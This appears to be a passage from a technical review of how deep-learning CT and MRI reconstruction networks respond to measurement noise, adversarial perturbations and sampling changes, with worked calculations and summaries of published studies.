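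The output also contained a cavity that the patient did not have, in a place where the FDK image was too dark. In Huang and colleagues' preliminary experiment with a fan beam, which is flat instead of cone-shaped, the U-Net had occasionally produced organ-like structures in the empty background. Both errors occurred without any disturbance to the measurements, so anyone repeating the test should first list the errors in the noise-free output to avoid blaming them on noise.

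### Results with Poisson noise

X-ray photons reach the detector at random, so two measurements of the same ray give slightly different counts. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Huang and colleagues simulated this noise for an exposure of 10⁵ photons per detector element, counted before the X-rays enter the patient. They chose Poisson noise over the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on image classifiers, because that method produces a salt-and-pepper pattern they did not expect in real CT data.

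The noise made the lesion hard to see in the output of the original network. It also shifted the patient's top surface in the image by up to 1 cm, or eight pixels, although the surface still looked realistic. The top of the body is one of the edges that this scan barely records, so its position in the output depends largely on the network's training. Because the misplaced surface is sharp rather than blurred, the reader has no visible sign that its position is uncertain.

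When Huang and colleagues added the noise, the false cavity disappeared even from the original network's output. Noise can therefore remove an error as well as cause one, and a single noisy scan is weak evidence about either effect.

Huang and colleagues then retrained the network on data with simulated Poisson noise. This made the lesion visible again, though smoothed, and reduced the misplacement of anatomy. They concluded that a limited-angle network must be trained on noisy projections. The same group's follow-up, *Data Consistent Artifact Reduction for Limited Angle Tomography with Deep Learning Prior* (2019), also found that such a network suppresses noise by smoothing structures, and added a correction based on the measured data.

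### How much noise one ray carries

If $N_0$ photons set out along a ray and $N$ reach the detector, the scanner computes the line integral

$$p = -\ln(N/N_0)$$

which is the total attenuation along the ray. A small error $\Delta N$ in the count changes $p$ by about $\Delta N/N$. Since the typical error in the count is $\sqrt{N}$, the noise in $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

Huang and colleagues set the attenuation of water to 0.02 per millimetre. A ray through 300 mm of water therefore has a line integral of $p = 6$, and about $10^5 e^{-6} = 248$ of the 10⁵ photons get through. The noise in $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{248} = 0.0635$. The lesion adds 0.004 per millimetre, a fifth of water's attenuation. A ray through its full 6 mm gains 0.024, well below the noise.

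The result depends heavily on the size of the patient:

| Water along the ray | Photons that arrive | Noise in $p$ | Lesion signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm | 1,832 | 0.023 | 1.03 |
| 300 mm | 248 | 0.064 | 0.38 |
| 400 mm | 34 | 0.173 | 0.14 |

The lesion cannot be detected from a single ray through 300 mm, but many rays cross it. The detector is twice as far from the source as the axis of rotation is, so its 1 mm elements correspond to steps of 0.5 mm near the axis. The projection of the 6 mm lesion therefore spans about 12 elements in a detector row at each angle, which gives 1,440 rays over 120 angles. Some of these rays only graze the lesion, and the average path through it is 4.7 mm, which gives an average signal of 0.019. The noise is independent from ray to ray, so averaging 1,440 rays divides it by $\sqrt{1440} \approx 38$, to about 0.0017, and the signal is then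 11 times the noise.

This best case assumes that every ray crosses 300 mm of water and that the rest of the body is known exactly, whereas a reconstruction method has to work out the lesion and the rest of the body together. Even so, the measurements contain ample evidence of the lesion, which the original network failed to use. The experiment supports this, since the retrained network showed the lesion at the same noise level.

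The calculation is worth doing before any lesion test. With a contrast of 20 HU instead of 200, the averaged signal would be only about as large as the noise. If a network failed to reconstruct that lesion, the dose might be too low, and retraining might not fix the problem.

### A perturbation that spares the lesion

In their third experiment, Huang and colleagues searched for a perturbation that would make the network erase the lesion. Let $z$ be the FDK image of the slice without the lesion, $z_L$ the FDK image with it, and $U$ the trained network. The search changes $z_L$ by a perturbation $e$ and minimises an objective of the form

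$$J(e) = \|w_1 \odot (U(z_L + e) - U(z))\|^2 + \lambda\,\|w_2 \odot e\|^2$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

The first term is small when the output for the perturbed slice matches $U(z)$, the network's output for the lesion-free slice. $U(z)$ is a better target than the true lesion-free image because it already includes the network's errors on that slice, so the search can focus on the lesion instead of correcting them. The weights $w_1$ are 100 in a 15 × 15 pixel patch around the lesion and 1 elsewhere, so an error inside the patch counts at least 100 times as much as the same error outside.

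The second term keeps the perturbation small. Without it, the search could choose $e = z - z_L$, which removes the lesion from the input. The network would then be correct to show no lesion, and the test would not reveal a flaw in it. The weights $w_2$ equal $w_1$, so changes inside the patch are penalized heavily and the search has to change mainly pixels further away. The factor $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and Huang and colleagues set it to 10. In each of 32 steps, the program calculated how $J$ depends on every pixel of $e$ and changed $e$ slightly to reduce $J$, with a step size of 10⁻³.

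The lesion remained noticeable in the perturbed FDK image but was missing from the outputs of both the original network and the one retrained with Poisson noise. Training on random noise does little to prepare a network for a pattern of coordinated changes to thousands of pixels. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect of distant pixels to the U-Net's wide receptive field, but the receptive field alone cannot explain how strong the effect is.

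Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about real scanners. First, the perturbation was somewhat visible outside the patch, and Huang and colleagues don't report its overall size, so it can't be compared with the Poisson noise. Second, they added it to the FDK image instead of the measurements. An FDK image from a 120° scan contains little of the frequency plane's missing wedge, but the search could put part of $e$ there, so some of the perturbation may not correspond to any possible measurement error. A stricter test would perturb the sinogram and run FDK on the result. For low-dose CT, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery* (2024) reports that attacks on small diagnostic regions can succeed while the image stays highly consistent with the original measurements.

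Huang and colleagues think such adversarial examples are unlikely to appear in clinical practice, but they did not test coordinated errors such as those from motion or poor calibration.

### What a test on one slice can establish

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often, because all three main experiments used one slice of one patient and one lesion. The slice was also 13 cm from the central plane, at the edge of the reconstructed volume. X-rays cross such slices at a steep angle, which causes more artefacts, although Huang and colleagues considered the limited scan angle the main cause of artefacts in their images. The projections were simulated, and the network had only 221 training slices.

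Even a test on 40 patients can miss uncommon failures. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) counted false lesion-like blobs in lesion-free slices from 40 patients. It found no evidence that its learned method creates many of them on familiar kinds of data, but notes that 40 slices with one noise draw per condition cannot rule out rare ones. A failure that affects 7% of patients would be absent from a random sample of 40 about 5% of the time. Simulated noise and lesions are easy to generate, so a builder can run each slice with a hundred noise draws and move the lesion around the body, but extra noise draws cannot replace more patients, who are harder to get.

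Huang and colleagues ended with four recommendations for anyone who benchmarks a CT network:

1. Model the physics accurately and evaluate the network on real measurements, because synthetic data alone give results that are too optimistic.
2. Do not claim that a method works for CT in general on the strength of a finite dataset. Many networks will suit only one application, though building known physical operators into them may help.
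3. Judge the network by a specific clinical task. Its images look free of artefacts, so a reader cannot tell measured structures from ones that the network filled in.
4. Use adversarial examples to explore the network's limits.

They added that deep-learning reconstruction was not ready for clinical use until researchers had studied such effects sufficiently.

### Noise tests from 2025 and 2026

Guo and López-Tapia (2025) note in *Diffusion-Based Limited-Angle CT Reconstruction under Noisy Conditions* that most learning-based methods for limited-angle CT still assume noise-free measurements. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) show the consequences in a much larger test, reported in *Projection Embedded Diffusion Bridge for CT Reconstruction from Incomplete Data*. They trained on chest scans from 40 patients, simulated without added noise, and tested on 2,960 slices from ten other patients. The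 limited-angle scan covered an arc of 120°, as in the 2018 study.

Their two noise levels lie on either side of the one that Huang and colleagues used. For a ray through 300 mm of water, an exposure of 2.5 × 10⁵ photons gives noise of about 0.040 in the line integral, and 4 × 10⁴ photons give about 0.100. The table shows the root-mean-square error (RMSE) in HU for four of the methods:

| Method | No added noise | 2.5 × 10⁵ photons | 4 × 10⁴ photons |
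|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 105.5 | 105.5 | 109.2 |
| U-Net | 36.4 | 42.8 | 66.8 |
| DPS | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.8 |
| PEDB | 28.4 | 37.7 | 61.7 |

DPS (diffusion posterior sampling) starts from random noise and uses the measurements to guide a diffusion model as it removes the noise. Wang and colleagues propose PEDB, a diffusion bridge that starts from the FBP image instead and also uses the measurements at each step.

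PEDB has the smallest error at every noise level, but it is about as sensitive to noise as the U-Net. If the errors due to noise are independent of the other errors, so that their squares add, noise contributes about 56 HU to the U-Net's error and 55 HU to PEDB's at the higher noise level. Wang and colleagues explain that the noise enters through the FBP image and that a network trained without noise passes it on. Their data-consistency step could not remove it.

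The same U-Net design was less affected by noise on sparse-view scans, which had 120 angles spread over the full circle instead of 240 within the arc. The noise contributed only about 29 HU, even with half as many views. This may be because sparse-view FBP images contain more fine streaks than limited-angle ones, so training on them teaches a network to remove fine texture of any kind.

DPS can add false anatomy to an image even though its error hardly changes with noise. In one high-noise example, it drew rib-like structures and air-filled lung where the patient had fat around the liver. The image was about as noisy as the reference and would have looked plausible. At that noise level, DPS also had a higher average SSIM than PEDB (0.844 against 0.809), so a benchmark based on SSIM would have ranked it higher even though PEDB generally added fewer false structures.

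Wang and colleagues scored whole images and did not insert lesions. Their results therefore extend the 2018 result to more patients but do not measure how often a lesion disappears or how far the skin moves.

Guo and López-Tapia did train with noise, and they built an estimate of the noise strength into their diffusion method, which fills in the missing part of the sinogram. They then gave the method wrong estimates. With full correction towards the measurements, image quality fell steadily as the estimate got worse. A weaker correction was less sensitive to errors in the estimate but generally less accurate. With no correction, measurement noise did not affect the results, but they became more random. The data were simulated electron-microscope scans of chromatin, the material of chromosomes, so only the pattern applies to patients.

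The type of noise matters as well as its strength. *DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) compared ten diffusion methods on CT data. One of them, decomposed diffusion sampling (DDS), reached a PSNR of 31.4 decibels on medical images from 40 noise-free views. With Poisson noise it dropped to between 18 and 20 decibels, even in the two settings with 80 views. Shi and colleagues trace this to the method's assumption that the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every measurement. In CT, the noise is much stronger along rays through thick parts of the body, as the calculation for 200, 300 and 400 mm shows. The benchmark includes a limited-angle scan of 135°, but without added noise, so it does not test the combination of limited angle and noise that caused trouble in 2018.

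### False structures and real scans

Diffusion methods can also invent structures when no noise is added. *Geometry-Aware Diffusion Approximate Posterior Sampling for Sparse-View and Limited-Angle CT* (2026) describes how some of them correct the part of the image that the scan records and let the learned model supply the rest. *Clinical Metadata Guided Limited-Angle CT Image Reconstruction* (2025) tested several methods on a 75° scan after training at other angles, including 60° and 90°. Two diffusion methods, DDS and DOLCE, produced false structures. DDS added a tube resembling a vessel in the lung, and DOLCE added a haze near the ribs that resembled ground-glass opacity, a sign of lung disease. A conventional convolutional network blurred the fine bone structure instead. In *Limited-Angle CBCT Reconstruction via Geometry-Integrated Cycle-domain Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*,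 Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) wrote that no existing limited-angle method both followed the measurements closely and avoided false structures, though they were introducing their own method.

Real measurements support the first recommendation of 2018. When Wang and colleagues scanned a chest phantom, a physical model of a chest, and kept only 120° of the data, the U-Net's error rose to 105.9 HU, from 36.4 in the noise-free simulation, a larger increase than their strongest simulated noise caused. PEDB's error rose from 28.4 to 84.5 HU. Part of the increase came from the phantom being harder for every method, since the error of TV, which involves no training, also rose, from 105.5 to 167.9 HU. But the U-Net's error nearly tripled, while TV's grew by about 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute the change mainly to differences in anatomy and scanner geometry.

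*Clinical Metadata Guided Limited-Angle CT Image Reconstruction* comes closer to the task-based evaluation that Huang and colleagues asked for. It applied a program that grades coronary artery calcium to limited-angle reconstructions of 21 patients. With FBP, the program put most patients who had calcium in the zero-calcium category. With TV and the other learned methods, it put some patients in too high a category and others in too low a one. The proposed method kept both high-risk patients in the correct category. The sample is very small, as only six of the 21 patients had any calcium, and the correct categories came from running the same program on full scans.

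The proposed method also takes clinical information as input, such as predicted diseases and the physician's impressions. The network could add calcium to the image because the notes mention it. Giving it another patient's notes would show whether the calcium comes from the scan.

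## Finding the measurement noise that does the most damage

The search for an adversarial perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ uses gradients, which describe how a small change in each measurement affects the error in the image.

### How the search works

The standard method is projected gradient ascent. Many papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because their programs minimise the negative of the error. It starts from a small random $\delta$ and repeats four steps:

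1. Reconstruct the image from $y+\delta$ and calculate the error.
2. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the error with respect to $\delta$. This takes one backward pass through the network, as in training, but the network's weights stay fixed.
3. Move $\delta$ a short distance $\alpha$ in the direction of $g$.
4. If $\delta$ has become larger than $\varepsilon$, scale it back to that size. This is the projection.

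In symbols, each round computes

$$\delta \leftarrow P\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad P(\delta) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|}\right)\delta$$

The search can work quickly, as the four-pixel scanner shows. In this example, the search may change the measurements by at most 0.01 in total. It starts with an error of 0.005 in each of the four measurements and moves 0.01 per step. The exact inverse magnifies only the error in the last measurement, so the gradient points almost entirely in that direction. The error in the image rises from 0.50 at the start to 0.87, 0.97 and 0.99 after one, two and three steps, where the maximum possible is 1.

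Because a real network is nonlinear, the search can get stuck at a perturbation that is worse than its neighbours but not the worst overall. Genzel, Macdonald and März therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the most harmful result in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (2020). The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step instead. It needs less computation, but *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) describes the repeated search as the stronger attack. Neither method reliably finds the most harmful perturbation.

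### Perturbing the image or the measurements

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) mostly perturbed the image in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*. They looked for an image change $r$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y+Ar)-f(y)\|^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|^2$$

This lets a reader judge the result easily by comparing the original image with the perturbed one. The method sets no fixed limit on the size of $r$; the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the number of steps together determine it. Genzel and colleagues prefer a fixed limit on the measurement error because it lets them control the noise level exactly.

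In *Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, Raj, Bresler and Li (2020) give three reasons for perturbing the measurements instead of the image. First, some measurement errors do not correspond to any change in the image. Second, a search over images can miss instability caused by ill-conditioning. In the four-pixel example, adding 0.01 of the alternating pattern to the image changes the last measurement by only 0.0001, and the exact inverse returns an error of 0.01. But an error of 0.01 in that measurement produces an error of 1 in the reconstruction. Third, if the real scanner differs slightly from the operator $A$ used in training, the resulting measurement error may also not correspond to any image change.

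The difference between searching over image changes and searching over measurement noise depends on the scan. In single-coil MRI with the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, every k-space perturbation corresponds to a complex-valued image change of the same norm, so the two searches consider the same perturbations. A scan with 15 coils that samples 15% of k-space records 2.25 values per pixel, so image changes can span at most 44% of the measurement space's dimensions. Errors that affect only one coil lie mostly outside that subspace.

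*On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) applies the search to the sampling pattern instead of the noise. For radial scans, it shifts the sampling positions with a single gradient step, and for scans along parallel lines, it flips eight entries of the sampling mask. According to the paper, these changes are not meant to simulate a specific scanner fault.

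### Setting the size limit

The usual limit caps the perturbation's $L_2$ norm (the norm used so far) at a percentage of the measurements' norm. This controls the total change but not where it falls. For a 320 × 320 image, a 1% limit would allow one pixel to change by 3.2 times the image's root-mean-square brightness if no other pixel changed. *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* (2022) reports a search for perturbations that concentrate the error at one spot in TV reconstructions of 50 synthetic images, with $L_2$ noise levels from 0.5% to 10%. When displayed as images, the perturbations were too strong at some points to count as imperceptible, except at very low noise levels.

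An $L_\infty$ bound limits how much any single value can change. In k-space, its effect is uneven because the central values are much larger than the outer ones. A change that is negligible at the centre can exceed the signal at the edge, which carries the fine detail.

Thermal noise, the random electrical noise from the patient and the receiver, is a better basis for limiting a perturbation's size than invisibility, which gives a hospital little information about its own scanner. Researchers can estimate thermal noise from the empty background of an image. However, a worst-case perturbation is far less likely than random noise of the same norm, so each adversarial test needs a second test with random noise. Genzel and colleagues ran both tests on fastMRI knee images and found that Gaussian noise as large as their largest perturbations did not impair the networks.

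They plot relative image error against relative noise level, which is more useful than reporting a single number because noise limits differ between studies. Raj and colleagues average the worst error found for each test image at a given noise limit. This average allows a fair comparison between networks but can hide very large errors in a few patients.

### Choosing which error to maximise

A search that maximises the error over the whole image does not specifically target lesions, because small changes over a large area can add up to more squared error than the loss of a ligament. Genzel and colleagues saw this on fastMRI data when they simulated a single-coil scan that sampled 17,178 of 102,400 Fourier values along 50 radial lines. Even large perturbations left the central part of the knee largely unaffected, while structures resembling tiny vessels appeared in the surrounding fat. Multiplying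 the error by a mask that is 1 in a chosen region and 0 elsewhere directs the search to that region.

The perturbation found also depends on the reference image. Some researchers measure the distance of the perturbed reconstruction from the true image $x$, and others measure its distance from $f(y)$, the network's unperturbed output. With $f(y)$, the gradient is zero when $\delta = 0$, so the search has to start from a nonzero perturbation. For AUTOMAP, an MRI network that maps k-space directly to an image, Antun and colleagues got substantially different artefacts with the two references.

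### Access to the network

The search needs a reconstruction method with usable gradients. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) mentions numerical gradients as an alternative. A program can estimate these by changing one measured value at a time, but for 25,600 complex k-space samples this takes more than 50,000 reconstructions per step. If a search fails because the gradients are poor, the network may look robust when it isn't.

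A tester without access to a network can run the search on a substitute network and try the resulting perturbation on the target. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this for 8× accelerated brain scans in *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*. They found perturbations using a U-Net-type network and an unrolled network, then applied each perturbation to the other network and to a diffusion model. SSIM fell for every model as the perturbation grew. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore doesn't prevent this kind of test, although a transferred perturbation may do less damage than one made for the target.

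Transfer can also mean that the perturbation has added a real feature to the measurements. In a CT experiment, Genzel and colleagues found that the ellipse-shaped artefacts in a U-Net's output were already present in the FBP image, so the network had not created them. Reconstructing the perturbed measurements with FBP or zero-filling is a quick check for this.

### Antun and colleagues' test of six networks

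Antun and colleagues ran three tests on six networks with different designs and training data. They searched for tiny harmful perturbations, added small but clearly visible details such as playing-card symbols and text, and changed the number of samples after training. A dash marks a combination for which they report no result.

| Network | Scan | Tiny perturbation | Added symbols or text | More samples |
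|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | Brain MRI, 60% of samples | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | Heart MRI, 33% | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN | Knee MRI, 15 coils, 15% | Severe artefacts | Moderately degraded | No further gain |
| DAGAN | Brain MRI, 20% | – | Blurred | Worse |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 angles | Moderately unstable, with severe artefacts | – | Worse |
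| Ell 50 | CT, 50 angles, trained on ellipses | – | Lost | Worse |

For Deep MRI, Antun and colleagues saved the perturbation after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 steps. The largest ruined the image so obviously that a clinician would reject it. The smallest was more dangerous because it was invisible in the input and its artefacts were hard to dismiss as unphysical. With AUTOMAP, both the perturbation and the artefacts looked like ordinary noise. A small heart symbol they had added to the brain image gradually disappeared as the perturbation grew.

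The networks that preserved the added symbols best were also highly sensitive to tiny perturbations. This is consistent with the conflict between accuracy and stability, but the six networks also differed in their scans, sampling rates and training sets, so other explanations are possible.

The test with changed sampling is the easiest to repeat because it needs no search. For Ell 50, Antun and colleagues created 25 sinograms with 1,000 angles each and kept every $k$-th angle, with $k$ from 2 to 30. The network was trained on scans with 50 angles, or $k = 20$. Its PSNR fell as they increased the number of angles beyond 50, more steeply than any other network's. The PSNR of Med 50, which has the same architecture but was trained on medical images, fell less steeply. DAGAN, which they tested on 20 brain images at sampling rates from 1% to 50%, also got worse as the sampling rate rose.

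A likely reason is that these networks learned to remove the artefacts of one sampling pattern. An FBP image from 200 angles has fainter streaks than one from 50, so a correction learned for the stronger streaks may remove too much. Discarding three of every four angles would recover the scan that the network was trained for, so the extra data are not themselves the problem. This matters in practice because, as Antun and colleagues point out, some Philips MRI scanners let the user change the sampling rate for every scan. They conclude that a hospital might need a separately trained network for each combination of sampling pattern, rate and image size.

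The experiments with tiny perturbations are harder to compare with one another because the penalty weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.001 for Deep MRI to 20 for Med 50, and the number of steps also varied. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on such settings and recommend trying several. They judged the artefacts mainly by eye, and Genzel and colleagues criticised the lack of a quantitative error analysis. The study is good evidence that each tested weakness exists, but it doesn't establish whether one network is safer than another.

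The version that Antun and colleagues published in PNAS in 2020 added an experiment on noise. They took the smallest Deep MRI perturbation, added random Gaussian noise with a quarter of its norm, and got the same artefact. The preprint had left open whether such failures are rare, but in the published version they write that these are "not necessarily rare events". However, the experiment started from a perturbation that the search had already found, so it does not show how often ordinary noise would come close to that perturbation.

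### Noise and rotations aimed at diagnosed lesions

Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) aimed the search at pathology in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*. They used the fastMRI+ boxes around lesions in multi-coil knee scans. Their objective was

$$\max_{\delta}\;\|S\odot(f(y+\delta)-x)\| \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|\le\eta\,\|k_i\| \text{ for every coil } i$$

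Here $S$ is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, and $k_i$ is the complete k-space data of coil $i$. The separate limit for each coil prevents the search from concentrating all of the permitted perturbation in one coil. The search took ten steps for each perturbation, with $\eta$ between 0 and 2.5%.

Morshuis and colleagues measured the noise in the image background and found it similar in scale to their perturbations. However, the limit on perturbation size applies to the complete k-space data, while only the sampled lines affect the output. At 8× acceleration, a perturbation placed entirely on those lines changes each sampled value by about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times as much as one of the same total size spread evenly over k-space.

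They tested a U-Net and an E2E-VarNet at 4× and 8× acceleration. They retrained both networks because the published weights had been trained on data that included the validation scans, and the reference images for the official test set are private. To fit the networks on their computers, they halved the number of channels in both and cut the E2E-VarNet from 12 update steps to 8. They expected the findings to hold for the full-size networks but did not test this.

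Targeting the lesion boxes damaged those regions much more than targeting the whole image did. Both attacks used the same scans, networks and noise levels, so the difference comes from the objective. The choice of objective also explains much of the apparent conflict with Genzel and colleagues, who attacked whole images and found the centre of the knee largely intact. E2E-VarNet gave better reconstructions than the U-Net at every noise level, but its SSIM in the lesion regions fell about as fast. Comparing its reconstruction repeatedly with the measurements offers limited protection, because those measurements contain the perturbation.

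A senior radiologist helped interpret several images. One patient had a low-grade sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which stabilises the knee. With 2% noise at 8×, the U-Net's image showed a thickened, swollen ligament that could pass for an acute injury, while E2E-VarNet's could suggest an old tear. In another patient, the ligament was ruptured, but the perturbed reconstruction made it look more uniform, so a radiologist could miss the rupture. The same noise barely changed an image reconstructed from the full k-space data. These examples show clinically meaningful changes in the worst case. They do not give a rate of misdiagnosis, because Morshuis and colleagues did not run a study in which radiologists diagnosed many images without knowing which ones had been perturbed.

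The second attack simulated a patient lying at a slightly different angle. The program rotated the fully sampled image, recalculated its k-space data, removed the unsampled lines, reconstructed the image and rotated it back. It tried every angle from −5° to 5° in steps of 0.1°, which required 101 reconstructions and no gradients. Rotation did less damage than noise. But in one 8× example, rotating the knee by 4.9° made the ACL in the U-Net's image fuzzy enough to suggest a tear instead of a low-grade sprain. The same rotation had a negligible effect on the image from complete data.

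The rotation test is closer to everyday use than the noise test, because patients do lie at different angles and the search varies only the angle. For the patient with the fuzzy ligament, SSIM dropped over a range of neighbouring angles rather than at just one. Developers can therefore estimate how often the problem occurs by measuring the share of angles at which a lesion becomes unreadable. Reporting only the worst of the 101 angles would exaggerate the risk, because even harmless variation between angles makes the minimum lower than the average.

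### Inserting a false line

Buğday and colleagues used the search to add something specific. They drew a short white line in the centre of the network's own reconstruction and looked for a perturbation that would make the network produce that picture. If $t$ is the picture with the line, $m$ a mask around the line, $n_m$ the number of pixels in the mask and $n$ the number in the image, the search minimises

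$$\frac{\|m\odot(f(y+\delta)-t)\|^2}{n_m}+\frac{\|(1-m)\odot(f(y+\delta)-f(y))\|^2}{n-n_m}$$

The first term rewards the line, and the second penalises changes elsewhere. The method needs no image from a complete scan.

The attack changed each k-space value by at most 10⁻⁶, took 150 steps of 10⁻⁷ and kept the most damaging perturbation found along the way. To simplify the calculation, it changed only the real part of the complex measurements. The researchers ran it on the pretrained fastMRI networks and compared images before and after the attack. The inputs in the table are zero-filled images, and the figures are averages over each dataset.

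| Network and data | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | Input SSIM | Output SSIM | Output NRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 | 34.2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 | 28.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 | 26.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 | 31.7 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 | 41.7 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

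The normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) for the inputs was only 0.01 to 0.02, so the perturbations were probably similar in relative size to those of Morshuis and colleagues, even though a limit of 10⁻⁶ sounds far smaller.

The line itself can account for very little of the drop in SSIM. On a 320 × 320 image, a line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide touches 182 of the 98,596 windows, so it could lower the average by about 0.002. The drops range from 0.02 to 0.32 and must come mainly from damage elsewhere in the image. Buğday and colleagues describe changes to the shape of the knee joint and false folds in the brain, well outside the mask. The damage also varied widely between images. For the U-Net on brain scans, the standard deviation of the NRMSE was 1.07, larger than the average of 0.76, so some images must have had errors far above the average.

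These results make it less clear that the attack succeeded. Buğday and colleagues cite final objective values of about 10⁻⁸ or less as evidence, but the pixel values in these data also appear to be tiny. For the single-coil knees, the limit on each k-space value keeps the root-mean-square change per pixel to about 10⁻⁶, if the Fourier transform has its usual scaling. That change was about 1% of the image, so a typical pixel value is at most about 10⁻⁴ and its square about 10⁻⁸. An objective of 10⁻⁸ could therefore mean an error as large as the image. The number of outputs that contain a recognisable line would be a clearer measure of success.

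The U-Net did much worse than E2E-VarNet on the brain scans, whereas Morshuis and colleagues found the two designs about equally sensitive. On the knee scans, E2E-VarNet had better SSIM but worse NRMSE than the U-Net. The two studies differ in network size, objective and type of limit, so we can't tell from them which design is more robust.

The printed pseudocode is also worth checking before reusing the method, because it restricts the real part of each perturbed measurement to values between 0 and 1. Raw k-space values are often negative, and setting all the negative ones to zero would change the data far more than the stated limit allows. The perturbed inputs are very similar to the originals, which suggests that the experiments did not apply this restriction.

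### Why standard scores did not flag the altered images

The table compares each altered image with the network's output for unperturbed data, an output that a hospital would not have. Buğday and colleagues therefore tested a check that a hospital could run. They reconstructed the same measurements with TV and with the network, then calculated PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM between the two images. If an attack changes the network's image but not the TV image, the scores should get worse.

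The scores for clean and perturbed scans overlapped almost completely. The only exception was the U-Net's SSIM on brain scans, which had an unusual peak near 0.10 for part of the data, but even there the overlap was too large for a reliable test. A network's image and a TV image differ in sharpness and texture even on clean scans, and this difference hides the effect of the attack. The search was not designed to evade the check, so an attacker who set out to evade it could probably make the perturbations even harder to detect.

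The negative result applies to scores averaged over the whole image. Buğday and colleagues did not test a map of local differences, which might show a line that is lost in the average. They also chose not to train a network to detect the attack, because attackers in other fields have repeatedly adapted to such detectors.

### From a drawn line to a realistic lesion

The line was a convenient target, but the method accepts any picture and mask. A false line could matter clinically because a meniscal tear can appear on MRI as a thin bright line in dark cartilage. However, a convincing false tear would need the right position, contrast and texture, while a uniform white line at the centre of the image does not have to match the surrounding anatomy. The experiment does not show that a perturbation of the same size could produce a convincing tear. Buğday and colleagues marked the suspicious regions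 themselves and report no independent reading by radiologists. The additional damage might mislead a radiologist further, or warn them that the image is unreliable.

The perturbation may also be large enough to put a real line into the measurements. A line 20 pixels long and twice as bright as the image's root-mean-square value would have a norm about 2.8% of the image's. A 4× scan would record roughly half of that or more, which is at least 1.4% of the measurements' norm and within the range of the changes to the inputs. A network that showed such a line would be reconstructing its data correctly. The perturbed inputs looked like the originals, which is evidence against this explanation, but a zero-filled image of the perturbation alone would test it directly.

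A central line also suits a search that changes only the real part of k-space. The inverse Fourier transform of a purely real perturbation has the same strength at opposite points across the image centre. A symmetrical line through the centre has this symmetry, but a lesion on one side would appear with a matching copy at the opposite point, unless the network suppressed it. A search for realistic lesions should therefore change the imaginary part as well.

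Buğday and colleagues suggest using the fastMRI+ annotations to copy real pathology, such as a meniscal tear, into healthy scans. Radiologists could then read the altered and unaltered images without knowing which were which. The share of healthy knees in which they report a tear would measure the danger more directly than SSIM.

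## Comparing networks with classical methods and diffusion models

Researchers disagree about whether neural networks are less stable than the sparsity-based methods they replace. These classical methods, which include total variation (TV), look for an image that agrees with the measurements and has few edges or few other components. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically produces unstable methods and that sparsity-based ones are more stable. Genzel and colleagues later found that networks were at least as robust as TV. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, found no conclusive evidence that networks are more sensitive than classical methods. Buğday and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field had still not reached a consensus, though they did not attack a classical method themselves.

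### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test computes a separate worst-case perturbation for each method, at equal size, with each method tuned for the noise level. In symbols, it compares the curves

$$E_f(\eta) = \max_{\|e\|\le\eta\|Ax\|}\; \frac{\|f_\eta(Ax+e)-x\|}{\|x\|}$$

for different methods $f$ on the same images and the same scan. Here $\eta$ is the relative noise level, and $f_\eta$ is the method with its settings chosen for that level.

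Each method needs its own perturbation because the search exploits the weaknesses of one particular method. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, by Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues, a perturbation computed for a CT network called LearnedPD reduced the network's PSNR to 3.4 decibels, while TV still scored 26.5 on the same measurements. A perturbation computed for TV lowered its score to 18.3, which cut its lead over LearnedPD from 23 decibels to 15.

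Tuning matters because a classical method is only as stable as its penalty makes it. Take the four-pixel scanner, which records the alternating pattern at a hundredth of its strength, and reconstruct by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Ax-y\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$, an error in the last measurement grows 100-fold in the image, and the method recovers the whole pattern. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the error grows 50-fold and the method recovers half the pattern. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the error hardly grows, but the method recovers only 1% of the pattern. A tester who fixes $\lambda$ in advance can therefore make the same method look fragile or robust, depending on the value chosen.

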